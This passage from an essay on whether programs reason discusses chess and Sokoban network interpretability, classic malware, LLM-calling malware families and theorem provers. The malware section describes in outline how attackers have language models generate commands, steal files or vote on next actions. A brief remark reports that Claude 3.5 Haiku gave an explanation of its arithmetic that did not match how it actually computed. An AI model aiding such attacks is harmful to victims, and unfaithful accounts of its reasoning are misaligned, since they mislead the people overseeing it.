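These results apply to difficult puzzles that Leela solved, not to its play in general. Sacrifices are also overrepresented. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent captures on the square the player just moved to, compared with 47% before the selection, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues could not explain why disturbing the square of the opponent's reply had so little effect, since minimax would depend on that reply. They also followed only one line of play in each puzzle,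 so they could not tell whether the network compares different lines, as it must for its look-ahead to be a search.

### Rival moves inside the network

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, looked for such a comparison in the same network. The study used 609 puzzles with two good moves to which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. One would expect this if the probability the network gives each move depended on where that move leads.

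Cruz also found traces of the player's moves three and four turns ahead, though the traces of the fourth were faint. The attention head Jenner and colleagues had identified responded to the same pattern of captures whether it came at the start of a line or later, which suggests a mechanism that works for more than one stage of a plan. But other patterns relied on other heads, and the heads involved also differed between lines that ended in checkmate and lines that didn't. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

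Pattern recognition and look-ahead may be compatible. A network can recognise the pattern "if I give up this knight, the pawn must take it and the rook then has an open line" and apply it to positions it has never seen. That would be a learned shortcut for looking ahead, but it would still differ from minimax, which follows every line in the same way, however unfamiliar.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the activity of a newer Leela network down into features, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the two moves the network rated highest in each position, they listed the hundred features that most affected each move. The two lists overlapped by 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network rated one move much higher than the other. Earlier features for one move strongly affected later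 features for the same move, but had little effect on those for the other move. The network seems to assess each move separately and at the same time.

In one position, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and ranked a pawn capture higher, at 35.8%. The network had detected that a knight blocked a black rook from defending h7. Its feature for the squares that the rook covered was active on the knight's square but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied that activity to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%.

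A white pawn on g2 made the network less likely to choose the winning move, even though the pawn had nothing to do with the checkmate. Removing the pawn raised the probability of the winning move to 91.7%. Leaving it on the board and suppressing only the feature that detected it had almost the same effect. A minimax program that looked one move ahead would never miss this checkmate, because it would try the move and detect that the game was over.

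### Solutions that the network overrides

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that such failures are common. They took the network Jenner and colleagues had studied and determined which move it would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Using nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and 23,601 that the network solved.

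Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to test whether the early layers had found the right moves by luck. This was possible because those layers play much worse than the full network but tend to choose checks and captures, which are often the right answer in a puzzle. The square of the later move was again unusually important, and a probe could read that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. So the look-ahead seems to have worked much as usual, and something later in the network overrode the result.

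The researchers suspected that the network favored safe play. Most of the forgotten solutions were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Its later layers also gave more weight to protecting its own king and less to threatening the opponent's. The researchers then used a technique called steering to shift the network's internal state in layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

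That is strong evidence that caution affects these choices, but somewhat weaker evidence that the network had "known" each answer. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before, so it does more than uncover hidden solutions. It makes the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles. With the change, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved.

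Besides choosing moves, Leela's network estimates the chance of winning from any position it receives. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it had chosen. Minimax always acts on such a comparison, because its last step is to choose the move with the highest value. Nothing in Leela's network guarantees that step, but the full engine solves these puzzles when its search program has enough time to perform it.

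The training method does not explain the mistake either. Leela's developers trained the network to match the moves that the full search favours, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93% of its effort on the correct move. The network's cautious habit probably works well in most ordinary games, but the network also applied it in positions where it is wrong. People do this too, when they calculate that a sacrifice works and then lose their nerve. Boghossian's standard requires a thinker to draw a conclusion because of the premises. In these puzzles the network did not meet even the causal part of that requirement, because the grounds for the right move were present but did not lead the network to play it.

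### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to play it by trial and error. They rewarded it for success but gave it no search program and no separate model for predicting what a move would do. Even so, the network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

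In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues asked whether a network of this design plans. To meet their definition, it has to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read from the network whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Drawn on the board as arrows, the readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

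To test whether the network acts on these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's internal state to represent the long route as the plan. When they changed the final layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of trials and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials.

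Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that the network's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it pushes a box.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the method in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network keeps several grids of numbers that match the layout of the warehouse. A high number in a "push right" grid means a box on that square will go right. In each round of computation, the network's weights spread these high numbers to neighbouring squares, extending the route by a step or so. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. This works like backtracking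 in an ordinary search program.

If two routes lead from the same box, their numbers suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. Shorter routes tend to win because they connect box and target sooner, although the network never calculates a route's length for this purpose. When the researchers removed the connections through which the two directions compete, both routes stayed active. Erasing what the route grids had stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other grids lowered the share by 10.5%. There are more route grids than other grids, but erasing only as many route grids as there are other grids still lowered the share by 41.3%.

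This account is more complete than anything available for Leela, and it applies to four other networks the researchers trained separately. It also let them predict how to improve the network, which had trained only on 10 by 10 boards and whose routes faded on larger ones. They made the weights that extend a route 1.4 times as strong, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level. A network that had memorised board patterns would not benefit from this change.

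The network repeats its computation several times before each move, and its grids match the board. Both features helped it learn to plan. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a more ordinary network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

### What the bots share

If reasoning is search, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* proposes, then a F.E.A.R. soldier, Deep Blue and the Sokoban network all reason, while the scripted guard does not. Leela's network is harder to place, because it looks ahead and compares rival moves but does not reliably choose the one it rates highest. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account sorts the programs differently, because it requires sentence-like states. STRIPS has such states, since it describes the world in logical formulas such as AtLocation(Home) and Wearing(Tie), and the planner in F.E.A.R. keeps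 a simplified version of them. Whether these formulas are thoughts is as doubtful as it was for the beads of an abacus.

The Sokoban network's plan resembles a map with arrows, and nothing in the network resembles a sentence. The network still generates possible routes, rejects those that fail and follows the one that remains. Programmers can write a program to compare future options, as they did with Deep Blue, or a network can learn to do so through training. Neither kind of program needs language, whether spoken or in Fodor's inner form. But each can compare options only in its own game. The Sokoban network, for example, has no way to take in the rules of chess.

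## Malware with fixed rules and malware that calls a language model

Malware is software written to damage, spy on or take over other people's computers. People say it hunts for targets, lies in wait and fights off attempts to remove it, much as players talk about game bots. A program can do all of this by checking a few fixed conditions, without comparing options. But since 2025, researchers have also found malware that sends questions to a language model while it runs and acts on the replies.

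### The Morris worm and Stuxnet

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to another. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one on the early internet. By the next morning it had slowed Unix computers to a small fraction of their usual speed, and administrators spent at least a day trying to stop it.

The worm first checked whether a computer already had a copy and moved on if the answer was yes, which should have kept the number of copies low. But Morris worried that administrators would make their computers answer yes falsely, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received a yes, according to the court documents behind eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*. This was far too often. A computer that answered yes 70 times would gain about ten extra copies, each of which used processing time and tried to spread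 further. An administrator who deleted one copy and soon found another might have thought the worm was fighting back, but the new copy had arrived from another infected machine under the same rule.

Stuxnet, a worm that came to light in 2010, seemed much more discriminating, because it sabotaged only one kind of industrial installation. Symantec, a security company, found that it required a particular model of controller, a particular communications module, and frequency converter drives from at least one of two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran. These drives set the speed of a motor by changing the frequency of its power supply. The Institute for Science and International Security quotes a further condition from Symantec's analysis, that the drives had to run at between 807 and 1,210 hertz for a period of time. In outline, the rule was

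act if (controller) AND (module) AND (drive) AND (807 ≤ frequency ≤ 1210 for long enough)

The institute thought Symantec had made a legitimate case that Stuxnet could disrupt Iran's uranium centrifuges, but it wanted more confirmation. On a computer without this equipment, Stuxnet might appear to be waiting simply because a condition in its code was unmet.

### Whose reasoning is it?

Morris arrived at the seventh-copy rule by reasoning that administrators might fake the answer, which would stop the worm from spreading if it always accepted it, so the worm should sometimes ignore it. The worm contained only the resulting rule. It had no representation of administrators or false answers, so it could not reconsider the rule when the rule turned out badly. Stuxnet's developers likewise had to work out which equipment marked their target. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien,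 2011) refers to Stuxnet's "final goal", but defines it as making the controllers work in the way the attacker intended.

Yet programmers don't draw all of a program's conclusions in advance. Stuxnet's developers could not have known what equipment every infected computer would be connected to. The program worked this out on each computer by applying a rule to evidence, which counts as reasoning under Lawrence and Maasch's definition, though it is no more impressive than what a calculator does. We can therefore say clearly whose reasoning it is only for one conclusion at a time. The author worked out why the seventh copy was needed, and the program worked out whether a given machine met the conditions. Deep Blue's builders left far more of the conclusions to their program.

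The fact that a program only does what its author wrote does not show that all the reasoning is the author's. If it did, the reasoning in every sum a pupil does after learning column addition would be the teacher's. Hauser answered a similar objection about the calculator's autonomy.

Legal responsibility is much easier to assign. A jury convicted Morris in 1990 for releasing the worm, and no one held the program itself responsible. By Boghossian's standard, that would mean the worm did not reason, but, as with the calculator, we learn little from this about how the program worked.

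### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives the probability of each output, given the inputs and outputs so far. They describe an agent by a goal, and assume that it usually takes whichever action serves the goal best but sometimes makes mistakes. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y, starts with a 50% probability for each kind of description, and calculates

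P(agent | x, y) = A / (A + D)

A = Σ w(u) P(y | x, goal u)

D = Σ w(d) P(y | x, rule d)

A is the weighted average probability of the observed behaviour over all the goals the observer considers, and D is the same average over all the rules. The weights w are how plausible each goal or rule was before the behaviour was observed. In an ideal version of the test, shorter rules get more weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor, so a long list of special cases gets very little.

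Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent was about one in 270 million. When it went straight to a balloon, the probability that it was a device was about one in a thousand. The test still classified a triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. Another triangle followed the walls and seemed to want to avoid them, but the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explained its path much better than the goal of reaching any of the four balloons.

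To apply the test to a worm like Morris's, suppose that it reaches 100 computers. Thirty have no copy, and it copies itself to all of them. The other 70 answer yes, and it copies itself to exactly every seventh one, which makes 10 copies and 60 refusals. One possible goal is to have a single copy on each computer, in which case the 10 extra copies are mistakes. An observer who doesn't know how often an action will occur can treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. A particular sequence in which the action occurs k times out of n then has a probability of

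1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, k))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items out of n. This gives three results:

| Description of the worm | Calculation | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that wants one copy on each computer and makes mistakes | 1/(101 × C(100, 10)) | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Device that reacts to the answer | 1/31 × 1/(71 × C(70, 10)) | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Device that reacts to the answer and counts in sevens | 1/31 × (1/11)⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |

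The probability of an agent is about one third if the observer compares the agent only with the simpler device, and about one in three million if the observer compares it only with the device that counts. Someone who knew about Morris's worry could suggest a better goal for the agent, to spread even where the answers are false, but that goal wouldn't explain why the worm ignored exactly one answer in seven.

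The result therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer considers, as Orseau and colleagues intended. In one of their examples, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. It counted as an agent if the observer allowed for agents that change goals, and as a device otherwise.

Even a high probability of being an agent would not show that a system reasons. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that suggests moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Without its search, the network only reacts to the current position, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. Like the stance itself, the test uses only behaviour, so it could not distinguish Block's conversation machine from a person. It can also miss reasoning that serves no visible goal. A calculator is easiest to describe as a device, although it applies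 its rule exactly at every step.

Behaviour that serves a goal requires an explanation, because something must have selected the actions that serve it. A worm's author did most of this selection beforehand, and training did it for AlphaGo's network. Only a program that selects its actions while it runs, as a planner does, can plausibly be said to have reasoned about them.

### Leaving decisions to a language model

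Malware that calls a language model does some of this selection while it is running. Such malware still seems to be rare. Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Cisco Talos, reviewed the field in 2026 and found only about nine named families, then found about 20 more samples with a new search tool, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

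In a larger count, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 samples with any connection to AI and found only 12 of them on customers' computers (*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, 2026). AI had helped to write some of the 12 and served as bait in others, but Unit 42 does not describe any of them as calling a model to decide what to do next. However, its customer data end in June 2025, just before the first reports of such malware in real attacks, so they provide little evidence of how common it has become.

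In some samples, the language model makes no decisions. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026) summarises an earlier Unit 42 study of a data-stealing program that contacted OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The connection did not work properly, and the researchers called it "AI theater". PROMPTFLUX, which Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) classes as experimental, prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's code. Its author called this component "Thinking Robot", the kind of name McDermott warned against in 1976. In the sample Google examined, the author had disabled the function that would install the new code, and the program could not break into a network.

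PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 under the name LAMEHUG, uses a language model for a real but narrow task. Google attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, and says it was the first malware its analysts saw querying a language model in a live operation. The program asks Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for Windows commands that collect information about the computer and copy documents, then runs them without checking them. The malware's author had already decided what to take and where to put it, so the model's task was closer to translation than to planning. The malware worked well enough to be used against Ukrainian targets, though Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reports that Google still considered it to be at quite an early stage. HONESTCUE similarly has Gemini write the code for its second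 stage. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that analysts had not linked HONESTCUE to any particular attack.

Other programs let a model choose what to take or what to do with it. QUIETVAULT, which Google has seen in real attacks, steals certain access credentials by fixed rules, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for other secrets. In August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced PROMPTLOCK as the first AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts or steals files and demands payment). PROMPTLOCK sends requests written in advance to a language model, which writes the scripts that search the computer and determines whether to copy the data out or encrypt it.

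PROMPTLOCK turned out to be a research project. A week later, ESET added that academics had contacted it about their own prototype, which closely resembled the samples. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* identifies it as "Ransomware 3.0", by the doctoral student Md Raz and colleagues. The university told Tom's Hardware that, in simulations, the system carried out all four phases of an attack: mapping the computer, finding valuable files, stealing or encrypting them, and writing the ransom note. It did this on personal computers, company servers and industrial control systems, but NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* adds that the program does not work outside the laboratory. The experiment is good evidence that a model can make these decisions in an environment built for the purpose, but much weaker evidence about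 attacks on real victims.

PROMPTSPY, an Android program that ESET (2026) reported in February, shows more clearly what a model can add. Most of it is conventional software that lets an attacker watch and control a phone. For one task, keeping itself in the list of recent apps, it sends Gemini a description of the screen and gets back a tap or swipe to perform. A fixed list of screen positions would fail on many phones because their layouts differ. ESET's Lukáš Štefanko told Computer Weekly that AI plays only a minor part in the program but could let it adapt to more or less any device. Google Threat Intelligence Group's later *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that the goal is separate from the rest of the request, so the same component could probably handle other tasks. Google had found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store. One request can cover screens that the program's author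 never saw, a kind of generality the Morris worm lacked.

The earlier Unit 42 study also examined a program that asks a model whether it is safe to proceed on a computer before installing other malware there. Stuxnet used a fixed list of conditions to make a similar decision. The list gives the same answer every time, and an analyst who finds it can tell exactly when the program will act. A model can take account of details that nobody listed, but even the malware's author can't be sure what it will answer.

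### Four models and a vote

CLOSEDQUORUM is a Windows program designed to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. Attackers usually direct malware by sending it commands from a server, but this program uses language models to choose its next action. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that it queries up to four models, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini, and takes the action that most of them choose.

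The models choose from a short list of actions. According to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026), the options include stealing data, running code inside another program, making the malware permanent, and moving on, although the sample has no code for moving on. If the models tie, the program follows DeepSeek's choice. If they all fail to answer, it waits and tries again. Fetterman notes that the models may refuse, reach a usage limit or return an answer in the wrong format.

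The planner in F.E.A.R. also has a fixed set of actions, but it computes where each one leads. CLOSEDQUORUM's code only counts votes, so any comparison of the options has to happen inside the models. A good choice from so short a list would be weak evidence of such a comparison, since a fixed order of actions might do as well. The evidence would be better if the models' choices changed sensibly when the situation on the computer changed, but Talos could not observe this. The public copy of the program has placeholders instead of the access keys it needs to contact the models, so the researchers worked out its method from the code and never saw a complete run. They also have not confirmed that it was used in any real attack.

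Some attackers already give models more freedom. Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, published in 2026, mentions ransomware in which an AI agent managed an extortion from start to finish, though not fully autonomously. Google describes suspected Chinese hackers who used an agent that switched between hacking tools by itself. Their targets included a Japanese technology company.

In such cases, the attacker supplies the goal, and sometimes the list of options, but neither the attacker nor the model's developer has decided beforehand what to do on a particular computer. If anything reasons from the state of that computer to the next action, it is the model. With the Morris worm, by contrast, one person had anticipated the false answer, chosen the response and picked the number seven before the program ran.

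## Theorem provers and logic solvers

Theorem provers and logic solvers work out what follows from a set of premises, which makes them the strongest case for saying that ordinary software reasons. The idea is older than the computer. In 1870 the economist William Stanley Jevons described to the Royal Society a machine that drew simple logical conclusions. In *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, Beeson calls it the first machine to perform inference, since earlier ones only did arithmetic.

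### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon completed the Logic Theorist in 1956. It proved theorems in elementary logic from a few axioms and rules of inference. To prove a statement B, it could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. The planner in F.E.A.R. works backward in a similar way, from "target dead" to "weapon loaded".

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe giving their program, the Logic Theorist, 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each. Its proof of theorem 2.85 was better than the book's, according to *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*.

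The program stored each theorem it proved and could use it in later proofs. This helped it prove theorem 2.12, which states that p implies "not not p". The theorem follows in one step from an earlier theorem in the book, "p or not p". Replacing p with "not p" gives "not p, or not not p", which is how the book defines "p implies not not p". With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program found a one-step proof in about ten seconds. After the researchers erased those theorems, it found no proof. When they restored only theorem 2.03, it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes.

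Newell and colleagues pointed out that hints help people in the same way, and took this as evidence that the program solves problems much as people do. That is fairly weak evidence, since a shorter distance to the goal helps almost any search method. They argued more convincingly that the program succeeded by choosing well rather than by being fast. They estimated that a program that tried every possibility would have needed hundreds or even thousands of years for theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

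### The Robbins conjecture

In 1933 Edward Huntington published three equations that define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum make no difference. Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Robbins's equation is true if + means "or" and n means "not". When x is true, "x or y" and "x or not y" are both true, so both inner negations are false and the whole left side is true. When x is false, one of the two inner negations is true, so the left side is false. It was harder to determine whether the equation and the two rules about sums imply the rest of Boolean algebra. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on the problem.

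McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, reports that the program EQP settled whether all Robbins algebras are Boolean on 10 October 1996, after a search of about eight days. Steve Winker had already shown that it was enough to prove that every Robbins algebra has two elements, C and D, for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP started from the opposite assumption, that n(x + y) never equals n(x), and derived new equations by substituting equals for equals until it reached a contradiction. The proof was only fifteen lines long. Beeson adds that the job was running in the background and nobody noticed for a day that it had succeeded.

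EQP also had to be selective, because the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, so two expressions can often be matched in very many ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of matching x + x + x with y + z + u + v, which can be done in 1,044,569 ways. EQP used a rule of thumb that cut these to 139, but it could miss a proof that needed one of the others.

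*The New York Times* reported the result on its front page under the headline "Computer Math Proof Shows Reasoning Power". The article also said that earlier computer proofs had been of easy conjectures. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* disputes that claim.

### How a SAT solver works

A SAT solver takes a list of statements and determines whether they can all be true together. ("SAT" is short for "satisfiability".) Engineers use such solvers to look for faults in chip designs and to draw up timetables. Each statement, or clause, lists alternatives of which at least one must hold. For example:

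1. p or q
2. not p, or r
3. not r

Clause 3 makes r false. Clause 2 then has only one alternative left, so p must be false. That leaves only q in clause 1, so q is true. This process is called propagation. Whenever all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the solver makes the last one true. To confirm that q follows from the three clauses, one can add "not q" and run the solver again, which will report that the four clauses cannot all be true.

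Propagation often comes to a halt before the problem is solved. The solver then picks a variable, gives it a trial value and sees what follows. Suppose a larger problem includes these clauses:

1. not a, or not b, or c
2. not a, or not b, or d
3. not c, or not d

The solver first sets a to true. This doesn't force the value of any other variable, so it also sets e to true, a variable that occurs only in other parts of the problem, and then b. Clause 1 now requires c and clause 2 requires d, but clause 3 rules out having both. A simple solver would backtrack and set b to false. But if it later changed e to false, it might try a and b together again and reach the same contradiction.

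Since the 1990s, solvers have avoided this by working out what caused the contradiction. If one clause contains c and another contains "not c", the remaining alternatives can be combined into a new clause. Clauses 1 and 3 therefore give "not a, or not b, or not d". Combining this with clause 2 gives

not a, or not b

The solver adds this clause to its list. It then keeps its choice of a and undoes its choices of b and e, although e had nothing to do with the conflict. The new clause immediately makes b false, and it will prevent the same mistake whatever value e has.

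A problem with 100 true-or-false variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Solvers can still handle many practical problems with far more variables, because a single learned clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 with two colours gives the same colour to some a, b and c with a² + b² = c². The proof took up about 200 terabytes.

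### Checking a proof in Lean

No person can read a proof of that size, and a search program complicated enough to find one may contain mistakes, but a separate, much simpler program can check the result. McCune did this for the Robbins proof. EQP could not write out its proof in enough detail, so he used that proof to guide another prover, Otter, to a proof of the same theorem. Otter recorded every step, and another program, simple enough for people to inspect, checked the record.

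Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft Research in 2013, makes this separation part of its design. In Lean, a proof of "if P then Q" works like a function that takes a proof of P and returns a proof of Q. Suppose that h is a proof that it rained, and f is a proof that if it rained, the streets are wet. Then

f h

is a proof that the streets are wet. The kernel, a small part of Lean that does the checking, looks up what f needs, which is a proof that it rained. It confirms that h is one and accepts the step. If h proved only that it was cold, the kernel would reject it.

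Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a mathematician, a search program or a language model wrote it. The check establishes only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, and Lean cannot find out whether an assumption about the world, such as that it rained, is true.

Lean's kernel checks proofs by applying rules exactly, so it reasons by Lawrence and Maasch's definition, which they say provers and proof assistants meet. If reasoning is search, the Logic Theorist, EQP and SAT solvers reason, but Lean's kernel doesn't, because it only checks proofs that have already been found. A calculator doesn't reason by that definition either.

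### Choice, revision and meaning

Provers and solvers do well on most of the six questions. They build each step on earlier ones, choose between possible steps, and apply exact rules to any statements of the right form. Unlike a chess engine, they are not confined to one game.

A solver can drop a trial assumption, such as "b is true", when it leads to a contradiction, but it never withdraws anything it has deduced from the premises alone, because in standard logic an extra premise cannot cancel a conclusion. If someone adds "not q" to the first example above, the solver reports a contradiction. Many solvers can list a set of clauses that conflict, but they can't determine which one is false. A person who found the streets dry after a rainy night would look for an explanation and might decide that the rain had stopped early. Researchers have designed other logics that allow conclusions to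 be withdrawn, so that "this bird can fly" is withdrawn when the bird turns out to be a penguin.

It is more doubtful whether the symbols mean anything to the program. In the first example, the solver would do the same thing whether p meant that a train is late or that a wire in a chip carries a current. Beeson tells readers who want to try the Robbins problem that they don't need to understand the symbols either. The mathematician David Hilbert held that proofs in geometry should still work if "tables, chairs, and beer mugs" replaced points, lines and planes. Henri Poincaré thought this was contrary to the spirit of mathematics, and in 1908 he compared it to a legendary machine in Chicago that turned live pigs into sausages.

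A logical rule is meant to apply regardless of subject matter, which makes it general in Shea's sense. It also means that a symbol such as p stands for nothing in particular, just as the calculator's 27 doesn't stand for 27 apples. The symbols for "or" and "not" more plausibly have meaning, because the solver uses them exactly as their meanings require. Someone else must first translate a practical problem into clauses, and the solver cannot detect a mistake in that translation.

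### Achilles and the Tortoise

A prover applies its rules without having them among its premises. This could look like a shortcoming, as though the program never had to accept the logic it uses. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895, shows why every reasoner must do the same at some point. Achilles and the Tortoise discuss a small argument from Euclid, which runs roughly like this:

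(A) If two lengths both match a third, they match one another.

(B) Two sides of a certain triangle both match a third length.

(Z) Those two sides match one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows, so Achilles asks it to accept another premise, (C) "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, because it hasn't granted that Z follows from A, B and C. Achilles adds that as premise D, and then needs E. When the narrator returns months later, they have reached at least a thousand and one steps.

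The extra premises never help, because the Tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. In a solver, clauses are data, and propagation is code that works on them. If a programmer replaced the propagation code with a clause stating the rule, the solver would derive nothing, however many more clauses were added. With the code in place, the solver doesn't need that clause. Lean can state and prove "if P, and if P then Q, then Q" as a theorem, but using the theorem still means applying it to proofs of P and "if P then Q", which is the same kind of step as f h.

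### Does a prover take its premises as support?

The regress is a problem for the taking condition, which requires a thinker to draw a conclusion because they take the premises to support it. If taking is a further belief, it looks much like Carroll's premise C. Boghossian distinguishes two regresses. The first arises if the thinker must infer that the premises support the conclusion, because that inference needs a taking of its own. The second arises because moving from the taking to the conclusion also seems to need an inference.

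In *What is inference?*, Boghossian explored whether rule-following could explain how a thinker takes premises to support a conclusion. Someone who follows the rule "answer every email at once" treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply. But to follow the rule, they have to recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that they must now answer it. That is itself an inference, so explaining inference by rule-following is circular.

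Boghossian also considered an unconscious mechanism that recognises the form of the premises, activates a stored rule and produces the conclusion. This describes a theorem prover fairly well. He accepted that it may describe quick, automatic thinking in people, but did not accept that it describes reasoning as something a person does. He argued that a fully rational person must be able to examine how a conclusion came about before endorsing it.

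Boghossian's later answer to the first regress is that in basic cases we have an intuition that the conclusion follows. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, grant that an intuition may need no justification, but they think it is still unclear how it could lead anyone to draw the conclusion without becoming another premise. Boghossian's example of a tennis player, whose general intention guides a backhand without any inference, is meant to answer this. The answer is plausible, but it makes machines harder to exclude from reasoning, because if an intention can guide a stroke without inference, a stored rule might guide a step in a program the same way.

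Defenders of the condition also point out that it would be odd to say, "My horoscope promises great things, so I'll pass the test, but my horoscope doesn't support that." They explain the oddness by saying that anyone who draws the conclusion already believes that the premise supports it. McHugh and Way reply that it is just as odd to believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. Yet a belief cannot always require another belief that there is a reason for it, or nobody could believe one thing without believing infinitely many. The oddness may show only that such combinations are irrational.

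McHugh and Way distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from merely treating them as if they did. Treating them this way doesn't require representing the support. Smithies thinks inference may require even this treating only in the trivial sense that one draws the conclusion from the premises. A solver that goes from "p or q" and "not p" to q does that much. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a rule built into a thinker's mind is enough for implicit taking, and that explicit taking also requires being disposed to endorse the step. On these views, the main reason to doubt that a prover infers is that its states may not be thoughts.

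Pettit's argument that robots cannot ask whether one claim is consistent with another also needs qualifying, because SAT solvers test consistency. But for Pettit, a reasoner must pay attention to relations like consistency because it wants to form its beliefs correctly, and a solver has no such desire.

A prover can, however, accurately record how it reached a conclusion. Otter lists the earlier lines it actually used to derive each new line. Newell and colleagues had the Logic Theorist print the subproblems it worked on, and could determine exactly how the printout corresponded to the program's internal processes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it explained that it had carried the 1, but this explanation had no such connection to how it did the addition.

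## Steps inside a language model

A theorem prover takes logical steps because programmers built it to. Language models are not built that way, and some researchers conclude from their design and training that they cannot reason. If so, there is little point in examining what happens between a model's input and its output, but if not, only experiments on the network can show whether it takes intermediate steps.

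### Arguments from what a model is

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, puts the argument in mathematical terms. A model has a fixed vocabulary and can read only a limited length of text at once. After training, it is therefore a fixed mapping from each possible text x to a probability for every token y that could come next:

κ(y | x)

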